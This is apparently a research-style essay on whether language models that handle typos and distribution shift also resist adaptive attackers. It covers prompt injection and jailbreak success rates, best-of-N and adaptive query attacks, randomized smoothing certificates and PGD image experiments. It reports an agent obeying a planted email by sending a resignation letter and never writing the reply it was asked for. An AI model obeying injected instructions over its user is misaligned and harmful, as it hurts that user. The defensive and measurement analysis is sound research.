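# Does robustness to varied inputs protect language models against adaptive attackers?

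## Two kinds of robustness and the claim that links them

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when its inputs differ from its training data. Researchers use the word for two properties that are easy to confuse. One is robustness to accidental variety, such as typing errors, noise, odd formats and topics rare in the training data. The other is robustness to sabotage, meaning inputs that somebody has designed to make the model fail. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, receive both kinds of input as soon as they are deployed. It is natural to expect that a model that handles great variety will also resist sabotage. Researchers have studied that expectation for years in image recognition, and more recently in language models.

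### One inbox, three emails

An assistant built on a language model might be able to read a user's inbox and send mail. The user asks it to summarise the latest messages.

Recent models lose little accuracy when their input contains accidental typos. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text with small surface changes. At the heaviest setting, the models lost between 0.63 and 1.79 percentage points of accuracy on average, and keyboard typos, the most damaging change, lowered accuracy by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found larger drops on tasks that need reasoning than on simple classification.

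Another message is in a format the model has seldom seen, such as a machine-generated log full of a supplier's abbreviations. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in use. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models tolerate mild shifts because their training data is broad, but their performance can fall abruptly when the shift is severe, as with a different language or highly specialised jargon.

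The last message comes from someone who wants to control the assistant. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a case, which the company's automated attacker found while testing its browser agent. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply.

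*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest based on much the same situation. At the easiest level, the user asks the assistant to summarise the two most recent emails, the second of which a contestant has written. The contestant succeeds if the defence does not flag that email and the assistant sends a message the user never requested, with the recipient and content that the organisers specified. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

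### Average case and worst case

General input robustness means keeping accuracy and intended behaviour across varied inputs that nobody chose in order to cause failure. The typos and the supplier's log both test it. Corruption robustness, the part that is easiest to measure, is the probability that a model is right on inputs altered at random, for example by noise, blur or typos. Adversarial robustness means behaving correctly on the worst input an attacker can find within stated limits.

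Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define the two measurable quantities through a single object, the error set E, which contains all the inputs on which a given model is wrong. Let p be the distribution of ordinary inputs and q the distribution of the same inputs after random corruption. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}[x \notin E],$$

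the probability that a randomly corrupted input lies outside the error set. Adversarial robustness also needs a measure of distance. With d(x, E) for the distance from an input x to the nearest error, it is

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}[d(x, E) > \epsilon],$$

the probability that an ordinary input has no error within distance ε.

Ford and colleagues wrote these formulas for images, but the email example shows how much the two numbers can differ. Suppose the email has 1,000 letters, distance is the number of letters changed, and ε is three. There are about 2.6 trillion ways to replace exactly three letters. If just one of those versions leads to a wrong summary, random typos will practically never produce it, so the email counts as a success for corruption robustness. It still counts as a failure for adversarial robustness, because an error exists within the limit. Adversarial robustness does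 imply corruption robustness when the random changes stay within the attacker's limit. If no change of up to three letters causes an error, then no random change of up to three letters does either. The noise in image experiments usually exceeds the attacker's limit, so the implication usually doesn't hold there.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe the contrast as one between average-case and worst-case performance. Their average weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world, so a rare failure barely affects the score. Worst-case performance does not depend on how rare a failure is. They also distinguish stability, which means that the model's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, even if that answer is wrong.

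The two kinds of robustness therefore have to be measured differently. A few hundred random samples give a decent estimate of an average. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why sampling fails for the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure. Evaluators have to search for such failures, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

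The formula with ε fits the hijacking email badly, however. It assumes an ordinary input that the attacker may alter slightly, while the sender of a hostile email writes the whole thing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made this complaint about much of the early work on images. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. Spammers, they noted, compose from scratch and need only get their advertisement through. For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a looser definition:

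$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f).$$

Here f is the model, 𝔄 is the set of attacks the rules allow, and the supremum is the highest risk of an undesirable output across those attacks. An attack doesn't have to be close to an ordinary input unless the rules require it. Evidence about tiny changes to pictures therefore applies to the hostile email only by analogy.

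### Attackers and how to count their successes

That definition depends on which attacks count. A threat model specifies this by describing what the attacker knows, what they can change, what resources they have and what they want. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the attacker could write one email but not change the rest of the inbox, could try as often as they liked, and wanted one particular message sent. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

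Attacks on language models fall into two families, jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to whose wishes the attacker defies. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it sits in a web page, email or file, as in the inbox example. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly aim at generally harmful content, while prompt injections aim to harm particular users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files.

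Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and internals and can compute which changes to the input push the output in a wanted direction. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to them.

Security research generally assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The rule goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, and Carlini and colleagues justify it by arguing that nobody can count on keeping a defence's design secret. A small secret such as an encryption key is acceptable, provided that the defender can easily replace it and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The LLMail-Inject organisers followed the rule by telling contestants how each defence worked, but withheld the assistant's standing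 instructions and the exact name of its mail tool. The assumption also makes for a cleaner test, since a defence might otherwise score well only because attackers don't know how it works. However, it can overstate the danger from a particular real attacker, who may know less or be less motivated. Gilmer and colleagues accept that imperfect malware detectors remain useful where attackers have little to gain from beating them.

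An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Many published tests use a static attack set, a fixed list of inputs collected earlier and reused unchanged. Static sets take little effort to run and make results repeatable. But a fixed set, as *AutoPI* (2026) puts it, measures robustness to "a frozen distribution", and an adaptive attacker need not stay within it. Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, let through fewer than 5 per cent of attacks on older benchmarks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tested it on emails from their contest, 32 per cent succeeded. Nobody had rewritten those emails to suit Meta SecAlign, and an attacker who did so would probably have succeeded more often.

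Figures like these are attack success rates. The term covers both the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal and the share of goals, or scenarios, in which at least one attempt does, and the gap between the two can be enormous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case from the jailbreak literature in which one method scored 89 per cent and its rival 31 per cent against the same model. The higher score credited a success if any of 392 responses to a harmful request complied; the lower one rested on a single response per request. A request that works 1 per cent of the time works at least once in 392 tries with a probability of

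$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

In their own experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, repeating each unaltered request 50 times at a setting that makes responses more random succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. A robustness score is therefore nearly meaningless without the number of tries.

Errors in judging success can also distort the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that each truly fail half the time. An automated judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both reports failure rates of 60 and 46 per cent, because its false alarms outnumber the failures it misses on the first system, while the reverse is true on the second.

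Much of this measurement happens during red-teaming, in which authorised people or programs try to make a system fail so that its weaknesses can be measured and repaired. One common repair is adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs produced by an attack, with the correct behaviour as the target.

### Three claims in one

The idea that general robustness protects against attackers bundles together three claims of very different strength.

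The prediction claim is that a model's score on one kind of robustness predicts its score on the other. Researchers can test this by measuring both scores across many models and looking for a correlation. The two could be correlated even if neither causes the other, for instance because developers with more money do better at both. Such a correlation would still help a buyer choose between two assistants, but it wouldn't show whether either is safe, because every model could fail against a competent attacker even if the ranking were perfect.

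The training claim is that training for one kind of robustness improves the other. A correlation between the two can't establish this; it takes a comparison between a model trained for one kind and a similar model without that training. The effect might run in only one direction. Ford and colleagues expected it to run both ways in image models, so that methods that move errors further from ordinary images would also help with random noise, and vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) raises the possibility in its title that the two are unrelated. Little work had tested the claim for text by 2021, when Wang, Wang and Yang called the transfer between natural shifts and deliberate attacks relatively under-explored in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*.

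The sufficiency claim, that enough general robustness makes separate defence unnecessary, is much bolder. It concerns an absolute level of safety, so evidence of improvement cannot establish it. A training method that halved an attacker's success rate would support the training claim, but attacks might still succeed too often for the assistant to be trusted with an inbox.

### A shared cause, and an attacker who moves last

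The best argument for a link is that both failures come from the same imperfect learning. Training strengthens any pattern that helps a model predict the right answer, including patterns that have little to do with the task. Suppose the word "urgent" nearly always marked the important sentence in an assistant's training data, and the assistant came to rely on it. The assistant will then badly summarize a newsletter that uses the word loosely, and an attacker who discovers this can cause the same error deliberately. On this view, an adversarial input is the worst case of distribution shift, and if a model makes errors on shifted data, an attacker will always be able to find some. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work that attributes both kinds of failure to such spurious patterns. Ford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about images from the geometry of noise, calling the two failures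 "manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon".

If that is right, the prediction claim is plausible, and so is the training claim wherever training removes the shared cause and not just one of its effects. The sufficiency claim gets much less support, because an attacker needs only one error within reach, and a shared cause implies only that a model with fewer errors of one kind should have fewer of the other.

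The diagnosis also may not fit the hijacked assistant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines prompt injection in its glossary as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. The assistant that sent the resignation letter interpreted the email correctly but wrongly treated the instruction in it as authoritative. Robustness to typos may even help a model understand a hostile instruction that contains them.

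The best argument against the link is that attackers can usually study a model before attacking it. Gilmer and colleagues treat attack and defence as a game and consider who moves first. If the attacker moves first, using a procedure that ignores the defender's model, the inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls this case easy. In practice, the developer usually moves first by releasing a model. The attack then depends on that model, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. If the developer retrains on the attacks seen so far, the attacker can start again from the new model. General input robustness, however broad the test, describes performance on inputs chosen without regard to this particular model's mistakes.

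This seriously weakens the sufficiency claim, but the other two claims remain open empirical questions. An attacker who moves last still has to search for an input that works, and a model with fewer errors may force them to make a million attempts where ten used to be enough. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and describes its aim as making attacks increasingly difficult and costly.

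## What theory says about random errors and worst-case errors

Researchers worked out the mathematical link between random noise and attacks for images. For one simple kind of model, the error rate under random noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. The link is weaker for other models, and almost all of the theory has to be worked out again for text.

### From an error rate to a distance

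A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, so the image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, have 3,072 numbers each. Gaussian noise of strength σ shifts each number by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Ford and colleagues start with a linear model, whose errors around a given image fill everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let x₀ be a correctly classified image, d its distance from the boundary, and u the direction straight towards the boundary, written as a list of numbers with length one. Noise moves the image by σz, where z is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Only movement along u can carry the image across, because sideways movement runs parallel to the boundary. The movement along u is σ(u·z),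 and since u has length one, u·z is a single standard normal number, however many dimensions the image has. The model therefore errs when u·z exceeds d/σ, and its error rate in noise is

$$\mu = \mathbb{P}[u \cdot z > d/\sigma] = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. Undoing Φ on both sides gives −d/σ = Φ⁻¹(μ), and so

$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

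(Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half, so the distance comes out positive.)

Suppose the model gets 1 per cent of noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, which puts the nearest error at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy is about σ√n from the original, where n is the number of dimensions, which here gives 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. So the model is right on 99 per cent of random changes of about that size, but a change of 0.23 in the right direction causes an error. The random change is large only because it combines small shifts in thousands of directions, and it moves the image by about 0.1 along any single direction. An attacker with white-box access can compute the direction of the nearest error from the weights and make the whole change in that direction.

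The formula also gives the error rate needed for a chosen distance. To push the nearest error out to 0.5, the error rate in the same noise has to fall to Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million. Slightly more than doubling the distance therefore requires a 35,000-fold cut in noise errors, and checking that cut would take millions of noisy test images. Ford and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which keeping errors more than 5 away with noise of σ = 0.6 requires an error rate below 1 in 10¹⁵. Their model for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, still got about 40 per cent of noisy test images wrong after training on noise of that strength.

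Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula need not hold for them. Ford and colleagues checked it by finding, for each test image, the noise strength at which 1 per cent of noisy copies were misclassified, and then following the model's gradients to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. For one picture of a panda, the model labelled 0.1 per cent of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

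### When the boundary is not flat

A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, does without the flat boundary, but it concerns the noisy copies and not the clean image. Let the error set E have any shape, and let μ, its probability under the noise distribution q, be below one half. For any margin ε,

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}[d(x, E) \le \epsilon] \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon/\sigma\right).$$

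The left-hand side is the share of noisy copies within ε of an error. The bound comes from growing the error set by ε in every direction and measuring how much more of the noise it covers. Among all sets that start with the same probability, one with a flat edge gains the least. Setting ε to −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side one half, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. With 1 per cent errors at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, and at least 99 per cent of the noisy copies are within 0.47 of an error.

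Ford and colleagues found that five image models were already close to this limit, so reshaping their decision boundaries could move errors only slightly further from typical noisy images. To move errors much further, developers would have to reduce the models' error rate on noisy images.

The inequality works in one direction only: if a model makes errors on noisy copies of an image, most noisy copies lie near an error. It does not cover the clean image x₀, which is at the centre of the noise, 5.54 away from a typical copy. For example, a model could be wrong on every input more than 5.7 from x₀ and right on every closer one. About 1 per cent of noisy copies would fall in the error set, and most of the others would lie within 0.2 of it, as the theorem requires. But no change to the clean image smaller than 5.7 would make this model fail.

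A very low error rate in noise does not show that a model is safe from attackers either. Suppose instead that the model errs only inside a tiny ball of radius 0.01, whose centre is 0.05 from the clean image, so the nearest error is at distance 0.04. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that in high dimensions Gaussian noise puts almost no probability near its own centre. Here, nearly all the noisy copies lie in a thin shell around distance 5.54. The chance of hitting the ball is at most its volume times the peak density of the noise, which is less than 1 in 10^7,000. This model would pass any noise test anyone could run, but an attacker who knew where the ball was could still defeat it with a change of 0.04. The email with one harmful misspelling among trillions is the same case in text.

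These models are hypothetical, but the image networks that Ford and colleagues measured mostly behaved more like the linear case. One exception was an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits, which resisted small adversarial changes without becoming more robust to noise. How well noise errors predict worst-case errors depends on the shape of a model's error set, which theory alone does not determine.

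### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analysed, gets round the tiny ball by changing the classifier. It takes an ordinary base classifier f and builds a new one, g, that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}[f(x + \eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the winning label has a share of at least p_A of the votes, and p_A is above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

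$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer. (With many labels, a bound on the runner-up's share can give a larger radius.) The reason is that an attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most votes stay as they were. For a given p_A, the base classifier that loses the most votes is again one with a flat boundary, at right angles to the shift. Its winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as the length of δ is below R.

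If σ is 0.5 and 99 per cent of the copies get the same label, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a change of size 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale. With σ = 0.1 the radius is 0.23, which was the exact distance to the nearest error in the linear example. Here, g cannot change its answer within that distance, whatever the shape of f's error set. The tiny ball does not affect g's answer, since practically none of the noisy copies fall inside it.

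Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that a certified radius was wrong. If no label has a clear majority, the system abstains, and an attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the radius that pushes the vote towards a tie. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. The base classifier has to classify noisy images accurately, which in practice meant training it on them.

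Accuracy falls as the guaranteed radius grows. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for radius 0.5 classified 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and was correct with a certificate on 49 per cent. For radius 3.0, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent. The certificate also covers only one measure of distance. An attacker who rotates the image or pastes something large into it will usually exceed the radius, even if a human would still recognise the object.

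Robustness to noise can therefore protect against an attacker, but only if the system takes a majority vote over its outputs on noisy copies of the input, and only against changes within the certified radius. An unsmoothed model with the same accuracy on noisy inputs has no such guarantee.

### Text has no agreed distance

Gaussian noise has no obvious meaning for words, because words are discrete. Researchers have therefore smoothed text with other random changes, such as masking words, deleting them or swapping characters. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion at an adjustable rate, while *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to mixed kinds of change. *CluCERT* (2025) describes the use of smoothing in text as still limited, partly because certification requires running a large language model many times.

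Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use masking, for which the trade-off between protection and accuracy is easy to calculate. The defence keeps a random subset of the user's tokens (words or pieces of words), hides the rest, asks the model whether to refuse, and takes a majority vote over many such subsets. If the attacker has changed r tokens out of N and each subset keeps k, the probability that a subset contains none of the changed tokens is

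$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k} \approx (1 - k/N)^r.$$

In the worst case, every subset that contains a changed token produces a vote for the attacker's answer. The defence can then guarantee the outcome only if ρ is above one half, even when the original vote was unanimous. If the defence keeps 10 per cent of the tokens, it can tolerate at most about six changed tokens, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If it keeps 70 per cent, it can guarantee nothing, because a single changed token appears in 70 per cent of the subsets. Cheng and colleagues report certificates at that setting, but their proof does not support them. Keeping very little text also lowers accuracy. In their tests, Llama 3 8B scored 68 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with nine-tenths of the tokens and 34 per cent with one-tenth.

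SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds as

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} a^t (1-a)^{N-t},$$

where N is now the number of copies and a is the probability that the jailbreak fails on any one of them. With ten copies and a = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4 per cent of the time. With a = 0.4 it holds only 37 per cent of the time, worse than a single altered copy. Voting magnifies whichever tendency is already there.

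The result therefore depends on a. The original certificate assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and replaces it with a probabilistic one fitted to data on how often attacks still work after such changes. The new bound is more believable, but it depends on the attacks in the data. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for wording that still works with typos in it, and ordinary persuasive English often does.

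More fundamentally, counting edits is a poor measure of what an attacker can do with language. Adding the single word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a careful paraphrase may replace every word and keep the same meaning. A hostile email also has no approved original from which to count edits. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, finds that certificates fit individual components, such as the part that processes an image. Certifying the whole chain, from the input to the generated text and the instructions the model follows, remains difficult, and current guarantees largely don't cover attacks on a model's safety or control.

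### What repetition does to a small failure rate

One piece of theory needs no distance at all, and it is the calculation behind the earlier comparison of one response with 392. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and 3,000 tries raise that to about 95 per cent. If the failure rate is cut to a tenth, the attacker needs roughly ten times as many tries for the same chance of success.

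General robustness therefore matters directly against an attacker who only makes random changes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied such an attack, which repeats a harmful request with random surface alterations until the model complies. The study found no clear relation between the content of a request and the alterations that worked on it. The attacker samples from a fixed distribution, much as a corruption benchmark does, and p is the failure rate on that distribution. But a failure here means complying with a harmful request, so a model's accuracy on misspelled exam questions does not measure p.

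The formula also requires attempts that differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case in which the same encoded prompt was sent a hundred times to a model set to give its most likely answer. The output varied only because of how the server batched requests, so the hundred tries were closer to a single attempt. Judging errors also add up over repeated attempts. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, it has a 63 per cent chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100 per cent when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, and 50 per cent when a model evaluated the answers more strictly.

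Real success rates vary from one harmful request to another, which changes how the share of broken requests grows with the number of attempts. If the average attempt on a benchmark succeeds 1 time in 1,000 and every request has that rate, 1,000 tries at each request will break about 63 per cent of them. If instead 1 request in 100 has a rate of 10 per cent and the rest are unbreakable, the average is the same, but 1,000 tries at each request will break only 1 per cent of them. Repeated attempts break the easy requests quickly and then make slow progress on the hard ones.

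Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this explains a puzzle in earlier data. For each single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over 159 harmful requests, it shrank much more slowly for most of the models, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because a few requests with tiny success rates dominated the average. Llama 3 8B was the exception because every request broke it within the budget, leaving no very hard requests to slow the decline.

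Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large n, the share of requests broken is then approximately

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, n^{-\alpha},$$

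where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values they use in a simulation, the average single attempt succeeds 9 per cent of the time. The formula gives 73 per cent of requests broken after 100 tries and 89 per cent after 1,000. Had every request shared the 9 per cent rate, practically all would have fallen within 100. Using 100 tries per request, they forecast success after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that rankings can flip. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations did worse than a rival attack on the first try and better by the fifteenth.

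The exact shape of the curve is disputed. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran up to 10,000 random variations per request on small open models and argues that the power law is only an approximation, whose exponent grows with the number of attempts. If so, extrapolating a fixed power law to many more attempts underestimates the attacker's success.

Variation has the opposite effect when it occurs among the attempts on a single goal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one success over queries with different rates as

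$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If 999 wordings of a request each work once in a million tries and one more works half the time, an attacker who tries each wording once has about a 50 per cent chance of success. Almost all of that chance comes from the one wording that works half the time. If every wording worked at the average rate, the chance would be 39 per cent. Jones and colleagues use the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict the worst-case risk in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their simulated attackers drew queries from a fixed source and did not adapt.

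### Attackers who learn from replies

An adaptive attacker can learn from each reply which wordings came closer and start the next attempt from those, instead of drawing again from the same distribution. The pᵢ in the formula above then rise as the attack goes on. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to multiply the next attempt's chance by 1.1. The probability of at least one success within 49 attempts is then about 66 per cent. Without learning, reaching that probability would take more than 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who measured p on the first attempt and assumed independence would greatly underestimate this attacker's chance of success. Biroli explicitly excludes such iterative attacks from his model.

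How fast an attacker can learn depends on what the replies reveal. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose that the number of queries needed grows as

$$\frac{\log_2(1/\epsilon)}{I},$$

where ε is now the failure probability the attacker will tolerate and I is the information, in bits, that each reply gives about the target. For a 1 per cent chance of failure, replies that leak a tenth of a bit imply about 66 queries, and replies that leak a hundredth imply about 660. The derivation treats an attack as the discovery of a hidden fact. That suits the theft of a secret system prompt better than a jailbreak, where the attacker has to find an input that works.

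Their measurements on seven models nevertheless fit the pattern. For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of instructions needed far more queries and did not show this relationship. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries, those who also saw the probabilities the model gave to its words needed about 100, and those who could read its full reasoning needed a few dozen. A provider can therefore make attacks take more queries by revealing less, even if the model is no more robust. This doesn't help once an attacker has the weights and can compute whatever the provider was hiding.

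## Image experiments that train for one kind and test the other

Researchers have tested the training claim by training two similar networks, only one of them on corrupted or attacked images, and comparing them on whichever kind was left out. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and their conclusions conflict much more than their measurements do. Ford and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are forms of a single phenomenon, another team concluded that they are independent, and others found that adversarial training made models worse at handling natural variation.

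### How projected gradient descent works

Nearly all of these experiments rely on one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). It requires white-box access, and researchers use it both to test models and to produce images for adversarial training. The attacker starts from a correctly classified image and a limit, ε, on how far any single pixel value may move. From the weights, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the loss. The attacker shifts every pixel value by a small step in the harmful direction, computes the gradient again at the new image, and takes another step. If a pixel value has moved further than ε, the attacker pulls it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. One round is

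$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\big)\right],$$

where xᵏ is the image after k steps, y the correct label, L the loss, α the step size and Π the pulling back. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a cheaper and weaker version that uses up the whole allowance in a single step.

Adversarial training runs such an attack during training, against the model as it stands at that moment. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, write the goal as

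$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst allowed change δ. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights θ so that the model still classifies the changed images correctly.

PGD can fail even when the model isn't robust. It follows gradients, so a defence that flattens them stops the search without removing the model's errors. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences of this sort, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the image, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They expect a real defence to help with noise too, so they recommend testing new defences on noise, which takes little compute.

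However, the check can mislead. The adversarially trained digit model that resisted small attacks was only 78.2 per cent accurate on images with strong Gaussian noise, against 96.9 per cent for an ordinary model. The adversarially trained model appears to have learnt to push each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes to a pixel but not large ones.

### Ten corruptions and four attacks

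In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici trained networks to resist adversarial attacks and tested them on common perturbations, and did the reverse with the same network design. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, to classify ImageNet photographs as birds, dogs, insects, primates or fish, with 10,000 images per class. With ordinary training, it classified 83 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. They reached the same conclusions with the larger ResNet-50.

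They chose ten corruptions, which they call common perturbations, from a list of seventeen. The ten were Gaussian noise, interference patterns, a square obstruction, blur, changes of contrast, brightness and colour, shifts, rotations and vertical flips. They dropped JPEG compression and coarser rounding of pixel values because these hardly affected the ordinary network. They kept only one of three kinds of noise and one of four kinds of blur because a network trained on one kind also did well on the others.

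The attacks were PGD, FGSM and a variant of each that pushes the model towards the label to which it assigns the lowest probability. The limit on the change to each pixel, ε, varied at random from image to image, between about 1 and 13 on the usual 0–255 scale. In the white-box tests, the attacker used the target network's own gradients. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed the changes on a different network and applied them to the target.

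Laugros and colleagues score robustness to a perturbation φ as the share of clean accuracy that survives it:

$$R^{\phi} = \frac{A_{\phi}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Training on all ten corruptions raised the network's mean corruption score from 0.85 to 0.97, but its score against white-box PGD only went from 0.00 to 0.01. Its score against black-box PGD was 0.73 with or without the extra training, and its score against the other attacks did not rise by more than 0.01.

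Another of their experiments makes this result less surprising. They trained networks on nine of the corruptions and tested them on the tenth. A network trained on every corruption except Gaussian noise scored 0.83 on Gaussian noise, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network. If training on nine corruptions helps so little with a tenth, there is not much reason to expect training on all ten to help against an attack. The network seems to have learnt to handle each corruption separately more than it learnt any general tolerance of change.

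In experiments by Laugros and colleagues, PGD training raised the network's white-box PGD score from 0.00 to 0.42 and made it much more resistant to the three attacks it had not trained on. Its mean corruption score stayed at 0.85, though the scores for individual corruptions changed a great deal.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | PGD training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
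| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
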